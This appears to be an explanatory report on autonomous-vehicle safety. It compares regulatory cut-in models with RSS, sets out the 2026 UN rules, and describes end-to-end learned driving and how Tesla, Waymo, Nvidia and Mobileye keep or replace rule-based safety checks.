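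Mattas and colleagues compared both models with RSS and with a simulated driver based on the regulation's cut-in formula. The four react very differently to the same cut-in. Suppose the merging car is 20 metres ahead, with a time to collision of four seconds. With the study's values, the fuzzy safety model brakes at 3 m/s², while RSS brakes at 6 m/s² or harder. Performance model 1 doesn't brake until the gap is down to 10 metres. The driver based on the cut-in formula doesn't brake until it is 3.8 metres, which leaves no safety margin.

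The researchers then replayed 99 severe cut-ins from the highD drone recordings of German motorways. Human drivers had avoided a crash in all of them, so a model that crashed had wrongly classed a preventable crash as unpreventable. The researchers also replayed 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, to test whether the models braked needlessly.

| Model | Crashes in 99 severe cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs | Included in Regulation 157 |
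|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 | Yes |
| Performance model 1 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| RSS | 0 | 786 | No |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 | Yes, as performance model 2 |

In the cut-ins where the formula or performance model 1 crashed, the human drivers had never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the cut-in coming and slowed early.

The fuzzy safety model braked needlessly in about 6.5% of the pairs and RSS in only 0.3%, but RSS braked much harder, in one case cutting the car's speed by 25 m/s. The human drivers braked hard more often than the fuzzy safety model. They slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, though often because of other traffic.

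RSS also caused some crashes in the simulated cut-ins. When a much slower car a short distance ahead drifted gradually towards the self-driving car's lane, the self-driving car could have got past by holding its speed, but RSS made it brake and the cars collided.

The amended regulation adopted the fuzzy safety model but not RSS, which had also been proposed. The comparison supports that choice if gentle braking matters more than infrequent braking. But Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model, and instead of using the RSS library's defaults, they assumed that both cars brake at 6 m/s² and that the self-driving car responds in 0.75 seconds. At 108 km/h, those values require a gap of only 35 metres, compared with 116 metres under the defaults. With the defaults, RSS would probably have braked needlessly far more often.

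### Testing the models on near-crashes

Ordinary motorway recordings contain few emergencies, so *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested the regulation's two performance models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake.

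Performance model 1 reacted in 34 of the 38 cases. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay across the 34 was half a second. It failed to prevent three of the 24 crashes that would have happened with no braking. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model takes the same time to react however fast the other car moves across, whereas people tend to react sooner when a situation is more urgent.

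The fuzzy safety model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, by a median of 0.7 seconds across all of them. In five cases it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

A car could win approval despite crashing where a careful person would not if the simulated driver brakes too late, or be refused approval over a crash that no human driver would have avoided if it brakes too early. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that wobbles in its lane and swerves across a second or two later. The fuzzy safety model might already have slowed for the wobble, which a competent driver would have ignored. Being too strict is the less dangerous mistake, but it would hold cars to a higher standard than the human one the regulation sets.

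The results for performance model 1 are worrying, but 38 cases can't show how often it would fail on the road. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who steered instead of braking. Every human in the sample avoided a crash, so no model could have avoided more crashes than the drivers did. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on actual crashes too.

The verdict can also depend on how engineers describe a situation to the simulator. A test might assume that the merging car holds a constant speed, although real drivers often speed up or slow down. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared recorded manoeuvres with simplified versions, using the same four models as Mattas and colleagues. The simplification significantly changed how often the models failed, and other ways of describing the manoeuvres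 gave results closer to the recordings. They note that Regulation 157 gives no reason for the way it describes manoeuvres.

Even an accurate simulation of human driving might not be a good safety target. In his thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) reports that drivers look away from the road less as a collision gets closer, but adjust only modestly to the risk of following with a short time gap. A benchmark copied from observed behaviour would include that weakness, just as a distance rule fitted to tailgaters would.

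### The 2026 UN rules and national law

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in general. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data. Its manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road.

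These rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the proposal, they rely more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on strict pass or fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its safety case, along with simulations and crash data.

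The forum adopted the rules in two forms because countries approve cars differently. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one as UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can write into national law. It also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US all supported the rules.

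In January 2026, the US representative said her country would publish the draft for public comment. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Earlier national laws had taken similar approaches. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests and reporting after approval. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving. None of these requires a proof that the car follows formal rules such as RSS.

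The UN rules apply the same standard to learned planners and hand-written software. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, calls this approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A company with a trained network must therefore meet that standard even if nobody can point to the rule that determines the car's following distance.

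This leaves manufacturers to propose how cautious their cars should be and authorities to judge whether the argument is convincing. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. A guidance document is meant to make their decisions more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as a draft that still needed restructuring before a meeting in September 2026. Regulation 157's simulated drivers are public, which allowed Olleja and colleagues to find that one of the drivers braked too late. Outside researchers can't check a manufacturer's benchmark this way if it appears only in a confidential safety case.

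## How end-to-end driving works and why companies adopted it

Engineers use the term "end-to-end driving" for three very different designs.

| System | Input | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to steering (Nvidia's PilotNet) | Camera images | A steering command | Match the human driver's steering |
| Jointly trained modules (UniAD) | Camera images and a navigation command | Tracked road users, a map, forecasts and a trajectory | Do well at all these tasks, with planning as the final goal |
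| Vision-language-action model (Nvidia's Alpamayo) | Camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt | A written explanation and a trajectory | Match reference explanations and human trajectories |

PilotNet comes closest to the literal meaning of "end-to-end" because a single network turns an image into a steering command without first listing cars or lanes. Most newer systems output a trajectory instead. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) explains that steering and braking commands don't carry over between vehicles that handle differently, so each vehicle needs its own controller to follow the trajectory.

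UniAD keeps the stages of the modular stack but makes each one a neural network. The stages track road users, map the road, forecast movements, predict which areas will be occupied and plan a trajectory. They pass each other learned lists of numbers, which can hold more than a box and a label. Training can calculate how a small change in any stage would affect the final plan. If the planner brakes too late for a cut-in because the perception stage passed on too little about the other car's sideways drift, training adjusts the perception stage as well as the planner, even if the change doesn't improve the perception stage's score on a detection test.

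A vision-language-action model starts with a network that takes in images and text and outputs text, then adds a part that produces driving actions. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this design in Alpamayo. The language network first writes a "Chain-of-Causation" linking a driving decision to its causes. In the cut-in, it might write that the car should slow down because another vehicle is entering its lane. A second network, the action expert, uses the language network's internal state to generate acceleration and curvature values, which the system converts into a trajectory.

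The language part learns by predicting each next piece of a reference explanation. The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. If a is the human driver's action and ε is random noise, training mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t a

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network must use this mixture to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's action. If a is −2 and ε is 1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is −0.5 and the correct answer is −3. On the road, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions for several steps until it reaches an action. Different starting noise can produce different trajectories, such as falling in behind the merging car or passing it. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to keep the explanations consistent with the driving.

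### Imitation learning and compounding errors

All three systems learn mainly by imitation. Training minimises the average difference between the network's output and what a human driver did in the same situation. Examples are easy to collect because every recorded drive shows what the driver did.

That answer can be ambiguous. The same view of a junction may call for a left or a right turn, so engineers also give the network a navigation command. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even on a single route, a recording contains only one of the trajectories the driver could have chosen. In the cut-in, some drivers would slow down and others would speed up. A network that outputs one trajectory with the smallest average error may choose a middle course and hold its speed, which leads to a collision.

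A network can also learn to rely on a correlation instead of a cause. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) left the car's past path out of the network's input because that path predicts the next few seconds of driving so well that the network might have made little use of the images.

The most serious problem, which researchers call covariate shift, appears once the network controls the car. Suppose the car's heading is wrong by half a degree at 30 m/s. It drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second, so after four seconds it is about a metre off course. Human drivers rarely let this happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The network's next output is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift even further from anything in the recordings.

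Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it always recovers at once, it makes an average of 0.06 bad decisions in a minute of driving. If it never recovers, the average is about 18, because the first mistake spoils every decision after it. For an error rate of e and T decisions, the average is eT with immediate recovery and, while errors are rare, roughly eT²/2 with none. Doubling the length of the drive then doubles the average in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second.

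Open-loop tests miss this problem because each prediction starts from where the human driver actually was. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, warned in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that a network trained on large amounts of human driving may look "amazing" in such tests and still drive poorly.

### Teaching a network to recover

One remedy is to add examples of recovery to the training data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes two ways to do this. For PilotNet, Nvidia shifted and rotated recorded images so the car appeared to be off course, and used them to teach the network to steer back. DART adds noise to the expert's driving during recording, which forces the expert to make corrections. In another method, DAgger, engineers let the trained network drive, collect the right responses to the situations it gets into, and retrain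 it on those.

Newer methods create whole scenes. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered the car's path in recorded drives, generated an expert-like response from the new position, and rendered what the cameras would have shown. Adding this data to real driving data improved all three types of planner tested. In *DriveZero* (2026), however, adding SimScale data to the training lowered the planner's score by 1.8 points in the first stage of a benchmark but raised it by 8.3 points in the harder second stage.

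Reinforcement learning, which Mobileye uses to train its planner, lets the network practise recovering from its own mistakes in a closed-loop simulation, where its outputs move the car. Nobody has to demonstrate each recovery, but the training requires rewards for good driving. If engineers write them by hand, they again have to decide how to weigh progress against comfort and caution. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is most useful as a supplement to imitation.

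*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares further training with and without closed-loop simulation. In simulated tests, open-loop training raised the pedestrian collision rate of one model, AutoVLA, from 36% to 75%. Closed-loop training then cut it to 12% and raised the share of tests in which the car passed safely from 23% to 79%. Another model, LAW, didn't follow this pattern, though closed-loop training helped all three models in the study complete the scenarios it targeted. These results don't show how the models would perform in other situations.

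Closed-loop training needs a simulator that responds to the car's actions, and companies now train networks for this too. A learned simulator takes the current scene and the car's action and predicts what the sensors will record next. The planner uses that prediction to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. Elluswamy explained that Tesla can train the planner and the simulator on the same recordings by swapping inputs and outputs. The simulator can also learn from recordings of bad driving, because it has to predict the results of bad driving as well.

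Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight cameras at once. Engineers can replay an old incident, such as one where the car passed too close to a pedestrian, and check whether newer software leaves more room. They can also alter an ordinary recording so that a car in the next lane cuts in.

Waymo (2026) built its simulator by adapting Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate lidar data as well as camera images. The simulator can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. According to Waymo, it also stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, whereas methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail if the new route is too different.

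Realistic images don't guarantee realistic traffic. If simulated drivers always brake to let the car in, reinforcement learning will teach it to push in. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that a video model with nine billion parameters had an error within 3.6% of what its developers had predicted from much smaller models. That error measures how well the model reproduces video, which is only part of what a simulator must get right. Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on real roads, though it has a commercial interest in this claim because it has more of that experience than most of its rivals.

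### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

In 2016, 27 years after ALVINN, Nvidia's PilotNet steered a car on real roads using a much larger network of the convolutional type then dominant in image recognition. Researchers soon added navigation commands, which made the approach more suitable for city streets. They also trained "teacher" networks on the exact positions of everything in a simulation, then used the teachers to train "student" networks that had only camera images. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, published in 2023, as a turning point because it organised every earlier stage around planning.

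Tesla brought end-to-end driving to ordinary drivers in January 2024, when it began releasing version 12 of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). The release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". While demonstrating version 12, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it had no code for roundabouts, unlike version 11, InsideEVs reported.

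By late 2025, Nvidia had published Alpamayo-R1, and Waymo had added a vision-language model to its driving software to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. In 2026, the larger version of DriveZero became the first end-to-end model to outscore the human driver on NAVSIM v1, a widely used benchmark. Tesla was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June, and Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London with a supervising driver on board, as IoT Insider reported.

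### Lost information and endless special cases

Tesla once used a modular stack, which Elluswamy says was much easier to debug. He gives two main reasons for abandoning it. The first is that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information, especially about uncertainty. If the perception software can't determine whether an object is a plastic bag or a rock, an interface that passes on only the likelier label leaves out that uncertainty. In a single network, the information can remain available until the car acts.

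His other reason is that "codifying human values is really difficult". Even when stopping for an obstacle, a car can brake early and gently or later and harder, and people's preferences change with speed and situation. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he describes a Tesla that reached a large puddle on a two-way road. It could drive through the water or cross into the oncoming lane, which was clear for a long way ahead. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would have prevented the sensible choice, and an exception for puddles would soon need further exceptions. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and argues that networks learn people's values from their driving.

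Some of his examples depend on reading another road user's intentions. One Tesla waited for the last chicken to cross the road, while another reversed and drove around some geese that were staying put. In a motorway example, the car in front of a Tesla spun towards the barrier, hit it and bounced back. The Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the impact, while the other car was still moving out of the Tesla's path. Software that only extended the other car's current motion would not have predicted a collision.

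Wayve makes a similar case. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall says every drive includes something new, so a car has to generalise from what it has learned. He mentions a worker unrolling material at the edge of a pedestrian crossing, with no intention of stepping out.

Elluswamy also cites two engineering advantages. A single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas branching code may be slower in complicated scenes. The network can also train on all the difficult cases together, which he says avoids the "whack-a-mole" problem, where a fix in one place breaks something elsewhere. He concedes that engineers still need thorough tests to catch such regressions.

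These examples make a good case for learning a car's preferences and its expectations of other road users. But company executives chose them, and successes alone don't show how often the same network fails. Sural and Rajkumar note that even leading end-to-end planners fail in some situations that simple rules handle easily. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the largest AI models "still hallucinate". Kendall partly agrees, saying that Wayve "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants the network's architecture to make it safe, and thinks combining the network with a rule-based stack often gives "the worst of both worlds".

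### How much more data and computing power help

Proponents also expect trained networks to keep improving as companies add data and computing power. Tesla says its fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, although it has to filter out a lot of uneventful motorway driving. Kendall thinks Wayve's current approach would eventually produce a car that could drive anywhere, given unlimited data, but says this wouldn't be economically or technically feasible.

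Naumann and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, measured how more training data affects a network that turns camera images into a three-second trajectory. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the trajectory from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. They estimated that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5%, 273,000.

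The fitted curve levels off, and its parameters imply that unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7% from its level at 8,192 hours. Part of that limit came from the network's size, because a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues tested the networks in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. With up to 256 hours of training data, more data let the car drive farther on average before it left the drivable area. Then the average levelled off at about one kilometre. Larger networks and altered training images didn't help. The researchers blame this partly on covariate shift, and recommend recovery data or closed-loop training.

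Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving, about 55 times as much as Nvidia's largest set. The models' training error fell roughly as a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in computing power reduced it by a similar proportion. The best use of ten times the computing power is to train a model about four times as large on just under three times as much data.

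In this study, closed-loop driving failures also fell steadily as computing power increased. Each model drove through 30-second simulated scenarios, and failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of their architecture helped, but Nvidia's network was simple as well. Waymo's models also had far more data, used five seconds of past motion, and chose from 128 candidate trajectories at each step.

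Waymo's models also had easier inputs, because another system had already done the perception and gave them the positions and speeds of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. The study is therefore evidence that learned prediction and planning improve with scale, but it doesn't test end-to-end driving from raw sensor data. The training error also began to level off at the highest levels of computing power. The models may have been approaching the limit of how predictable traffic is, but Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect repeated training data and information lost at the interface with perception. If the interface is responsible, the result supports Tesla's argument, but they leave the question open.

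The planner's design also affects these curves. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares a planner that outputs a single trajectory with one that generates trajectories from noise. The single-trajectory planner did slightly better with little data, but its gains shrank as the data grew. The noise-based planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest data set.

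None of these studies measures failures as rare as those that matter for a driverless car. Steady improvement of this kind can also require a huge increase in computing power. If ten times the computing power halved the failure rate, for example, reducing it a thousandfold would take about ten billion times as much. Choosing better data may be more efficient. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

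### Driving in new cities

Companies often cite transfer to new places as the best evidence that their networks have learned general driving skills. Elluswamy says that Tesla trained the first software it released in China without Chinese data. Waabi reports that its software, trained on one model of lorry, drove a different make without new data.

*Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it or using detailed maps. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from another 47%. Wayve (2026) later put the total at more than 500 cities in a year. The 90-city tour included over 10,000 hours of supervised driving, but Wayve doesn't report how often the supervisors had to take over, so the tour shows that the model could cope with unfamiliar streets but not how reliably.

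Local data still helped when Wayve moved from Britain to the United States. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the software performed nearly as well as it had in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. That driving included right turns at red lights, which the software could not have learned from driving in London.

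## Which parts of the driving system were replaced

Companies that adopted end-to-end driving kept different parts of the older software. The table covers the eight parts that matter most to the dispute. "Readable" means the part produces output a person or another program can use. "Not stated" means the answer isn't clear from the company's main public descriptions of its system from 2025 and 2026.

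| Part | Tesla | Waymo | Nvidia | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing state | Optional output | Learned, readable | Kept in a second stack | Mostly learned, readable |
| Map | Navigation map only | Detailed map, as one input | Not stated | Detailed map, built automatically |
| Prediction | Optional output | Learned, readable | Inside the learned model | Hand-written worst-case limits; the rest not stated |
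| Planner | Learned | Learned | Learned, plus a second planner | Learned |
| Simulator | Learned | Learned, from readable scenes | Learned and physics-based | Uses its own maps; the rest not stated |
| Safety specification | Not stated | Physical limits and traffic law | Rule-based limits | RSS, hand-written |
| Runtime checker | Not stated | Learned, at least in part | Hand-written rules | RSS, hand-written |
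| Emergency braking | For human drivers; the rest not stated | Not stated | Hand-written rules | Included; method not stated |

### Sensing state and maps

Tesla's software no longer has to list the vehicles and road edges around the car before it chooses an action. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy explained that the network can still output this list if engineers request it, and can also output which space around the car is occupied or a plain-language explanation of a decision. He called these outputs auxiliary because only the control actions move the car. Engineers use the auxiliary outputs to improve training and investigate mistakes.

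They can also attach these outputs during training and remove them on the road, Elluswamy said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. One output, a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings, takes hundreds of milliseconds to produce. The network issues a new command about every 28 milliseconds, so the car can't wait for a new reconstruction each time.

This makes it harder to add a checker based on RSS, which needs the distance and speed of the merging car throughout a cut-in. The checker would lack those numbers if Tesla removed the readable outputs from cars on the road, and even if Tesla kept them, they may not reflect what determined the car's actions. Elluswamy thinks the readable outputs provide some assurance about safety, and they do help engineers find faults, but the network could output the merging car's position correctly and still not slow the Tesla down.

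Waymo kept the sensing state. According to Waymo's December 2025 account, its network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their properties. The network also produces embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers like those that UniAD's stages pass to one another, and sends both outputs to later parts of the system. Waymo uses the readable list to check trajectories in the car, run simulations and score the driving.

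The companies disagree even more about maps. Teslarati reports that Tesla's network receives a navigation map but not a high-definition one. Wayve also drove its 90-city tour without detailed maps. Waymo still uses them as an input alongside its sensors. The maps help when visibility is poor, and they let the car's computer devote its processing to what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

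Mobileye builds its maps from data sent by its customers' cars. Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US financial regulator, records 34.5 billion miles of road data from more than 8 million vehicles that year. The maps show the shape of the road, the usual speeds, who has right of way and which traffic light applies to which lane. The RSS proof takes some of this information as given.

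### Prediction and planning

All four companies now use learned planners. Mobileye trains its planner by self-play, in which many simulated drivers practise in traffic with one another. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the original RSS paper, presented this as new on the company's January 2026 earnings call.

Prediction remains in different forms. The part of Waymo's model that generates the car's trajectory also outputs forecasts for other road users. Tesla's network can output forecasts too, but the car can drive without them. In Nvidia's Alpamayo, any prediction about the merging driver is part of the model's internal state and may appear in its written explanation.

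Mobileye's software predicts other road users' intentions, so the planner has to consider only their plausible actions. RSS then adds worst-case limits that engineers wrote, however confident the software is in its predictions.

Waymo and Mobileye have each added a vision-language model, a slower network that interprets images using general knowledge. Waymo found these models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so it uses them only to give the planner hints. Shashua gives the example of a police officer signalling that the road ahead is closed. Mobileye's safety layer prevents the car from hitting the officer, but it can't work out that the car should wait or take another route instead of driving round him, so the vision-language model does that. This model can run less often than perception, which typically processes ten frames a second, and the car can also use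 a larger model in the cloud.

Shashua also dismissed the argument over "data in/commands out" as a false debate, because "no legitimate actors" build cars that way. This seems to conflict with Elluswamy's description of a single network that takes in camera video, sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration. Shashua's claim is more convincing about development, since Tesla also needs readable outputs, selected data and a simulator to train that network.

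Axios groups Wayve with Tesla, which fits Kendall's wish to make the network safe through its own architecture.

### Simulators and the people who write the penalties

Tesla's learned simulator can use information that the driving network never receives. Elluswamy says this lets engineers verify the two networks separately. He also says the simulator penalises collisions, and that the penalty can come from a model or from "explicit collision checks".

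An explicit collision check is a hand-written rule, but much weaker than an RSS safe distance because it penalises the network only when two simulated vehicles touch. Following 20 metres behind another car at motorway speed goes unpenalised unless the car in front brakes hard. The network therefore learns to keep a longer gap only if the simulated traffic contains enough hard braking.

Waymo's simulator uses a trained network to generate camera and lidar data from a readable description of the scene. Other programs can still use that description to find where every vehicle is. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt.

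Waymo adapts one large foundation model into a driver, a simulator that tests it and a critic that looks for bad driving. It then trains a smaller, faster "student" from each of these three "teachers". Waymo says that without a good critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But three models adapted from the same original could have the same weaknesses. If the foundation model represents an unusual trailer badly, the driver may misjudge it, the simulator may draw it wrongly and the critic may miss the errors. Evidence from outside the model is therefore important, and Waymo also uses rider feedback and the judgement of human experts.

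Nvidia simulates sensors using both physical equations and neural networks, according to its 2025 safety report. In June 2026, it added OmniDreams, a learned simulator for generating rare situations (Nvidia, 2026). Mobileye takes road layouts from its maps and accounts for the errors its perception software typically makes, so the planner doesn't learn to rely on perfect measurements.

### Waymo's learned checker

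In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its driving model generates. In August 2026, it added that this layer is AI-based. The layer uses techniques including reinforcement learning to check every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

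In December, Waymo claimed that its design had advantages over both pure end-to-end and modular systems. The August account rejects pure end-to-end driving more forcefully but doesn't reverse that earlier position.

An RSS checker is hand-written and works differently from a learned one. In the cut-in, it calculates a safe distance of 133 metres, compares it with the actual gap of 20 metres, and determines which car must respond. The same measurements always give the same answer, and anyone with the formula can repeat the calculation after a crash. Engineers can also prove what the rule guarantees for all speeds and distances.

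Engineers might build a learned checker by training a network on labelled examples to classify trajectories as safe or unsafe. Whether it classifies a new trajectory correctly depends on how well it generalises from those examples. It might classify a 40-metre gap at motorway speed as safe because the car in front kept going in nearly all the similar examples. Engineers could add examples of hard braking, but they would still have to test how the network responded to them.

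To show with 95% confidence that its checker misses fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous trajectories, Waymo would need to test it on about 30,000 independent examples of such trajectories without a single miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of situation tested, and Waymo would have to repeat the tests after retraining the checker. A hand-written checker also needs tests, because its measurements may be wrong or its code may have bugs, but engineers can prove that its logic is correct.

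In return, a learned checker can judge situations that nobody has written a formula for. It might reject a plan to maintain speed while passing a pedestrian who is looking at her phone, even though RSS would allow this if the car had priority. It might also reject fewer harmless manoeuvres, since it doesn't have to assume worst-case behaviour from every other driver.

Waymo's description fits at least two designs. In one, networks estimate where everything is and how it may move, and a fixed formula compares those estimates with a limit engineers wrote. In the other, a trained network determines directly whether the trajectory breaks the limit. A "hard" limit is exact in the first design, even if the estimates are wrong, but only as reliable as the network's training in the second. Neither account specifies the limits or which design Waymo uses, so outsiders can't work out how much room the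 checker would require in the cut-in.

It is also unclear how independent the checker is. According to the December account, the readable objects that the foundation model produces make validation in the car possible. The part of the model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". At least some of the checker's information therefore seems to come from the system it is checking. If that system fails to detect a stopped lorry, the planner may direct the car towards it and the checker may approve the trajectory. Separate perception software for the checker would reduce this risk, but neither account describes any.

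### Nvidia's second stack and emergency braking

Nvidia added a learned driver without removing its modular stack. Nvidia says its driving software pairs an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". It assigns the core driving to the end-to-end stack, while the second stack provides redundancy and guardrails. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani calls the second stack a "parallel classical safety stack" and says the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. The first car to use this software is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which offers driver assistance that a person must supervise.

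"Classical" driving software can include neural networks. According to Nvidia's safety report, the older generation already used several for perception. The hand-written part is mainly the rules for acting on what the car perceives. In June 2026, Nvidia described these guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and included automatic emergency braking among its active safety features. "Rule-based" is the more informative term because a trained network can also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input.

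Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the reason for keeping both is that Alpamayo can reason about a situation, but "we don't know what it can't do", according to techyes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview*.

The two stacks might disagree in the cut-in, with Alpamayo holding its speed and the classical stack braking. Huang lists "a policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), and this evaluator presumably decides between the stacks. Nvidia doesn't explain how in its description of its driving software. If the evaluator steps in only when a crash is close, the classical stack is in effect an emergency brake, but if the evaluator enforces a minimum gap all the time, it influences everyday driving as RSS does.

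The software also contains tens of thousands of monitors, a company representative told S&P Global. These detect errors and corrupted data so that the car can ignore unreliable results. Their purpose is functional safety, so they wouldn't necessarily flag an uncorrupted plan to follow another car too closely.

By November 2026, Nvidia was marketing an "Alpamayo Stack", which combines the model with Nvidia's "independent safety safeguards". Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Nvidia still describes a separate check under the new name, but its wording promises less than before, since a safeguard needn't include a complete second planner.

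Emergency braking is also common in cars without self-driving software. Elluswamy showed a chart comparing the miles between collisions for cars using Full Self-Driving and for human-driven cars with and without active safety features, so Tesla still provides such features to human drivers. He didn't explain whether these features can override the network. Mobileye counts automatic emergency braking among the basic driver-assistance features. A conventional emergency brake acts too late to be a good substitute for a safe-distance rule.

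### Where RSS runs in 2026

Mobileye still uses RSS in SuperVision, a driver-assistance system now on sale. The system has eleven cameras and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, provided they keep watching. Mobileye states in its annual report that RSS "constrains the driving decisions" in SuperVision so that they comply with a formally proven model.

SuperVision first went on sale in 2021 in cars from ZEEKR, a Chinese brand owned by Geely. Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 systems to ZEEKR, Polestar and other brands by the end of 2025. That is about 0.15% of the 230 million vehicles that contain Mobileye's chips. Most of the rest have simpler features such as collision warnings, and the report's description of those systems doesn't mention RSS.

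Mobileye also plans to use RSS in three products that were not yet in commercial use when it filed the report:

- Surround ADAS, a cheaper system for hands-off motorway driving under supervision
- Chauffeur, which will let the driver look away from the road in some conditions
- Drive, a system for vehicles with no driver

In January 2026, Shashua expected Volkswagen's robotaxi company MOIA, which is due to use Drive, to remove its safety drivers that year. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that Mobileye also plans to run driverless taxis itself. At the start of 2026, then, every RSS product customers could buy still relied on a person to watch the road. SuperVision shows that RSS can run in ordinary cars, but a good safety record for it would be partly due to its drivers' attention.

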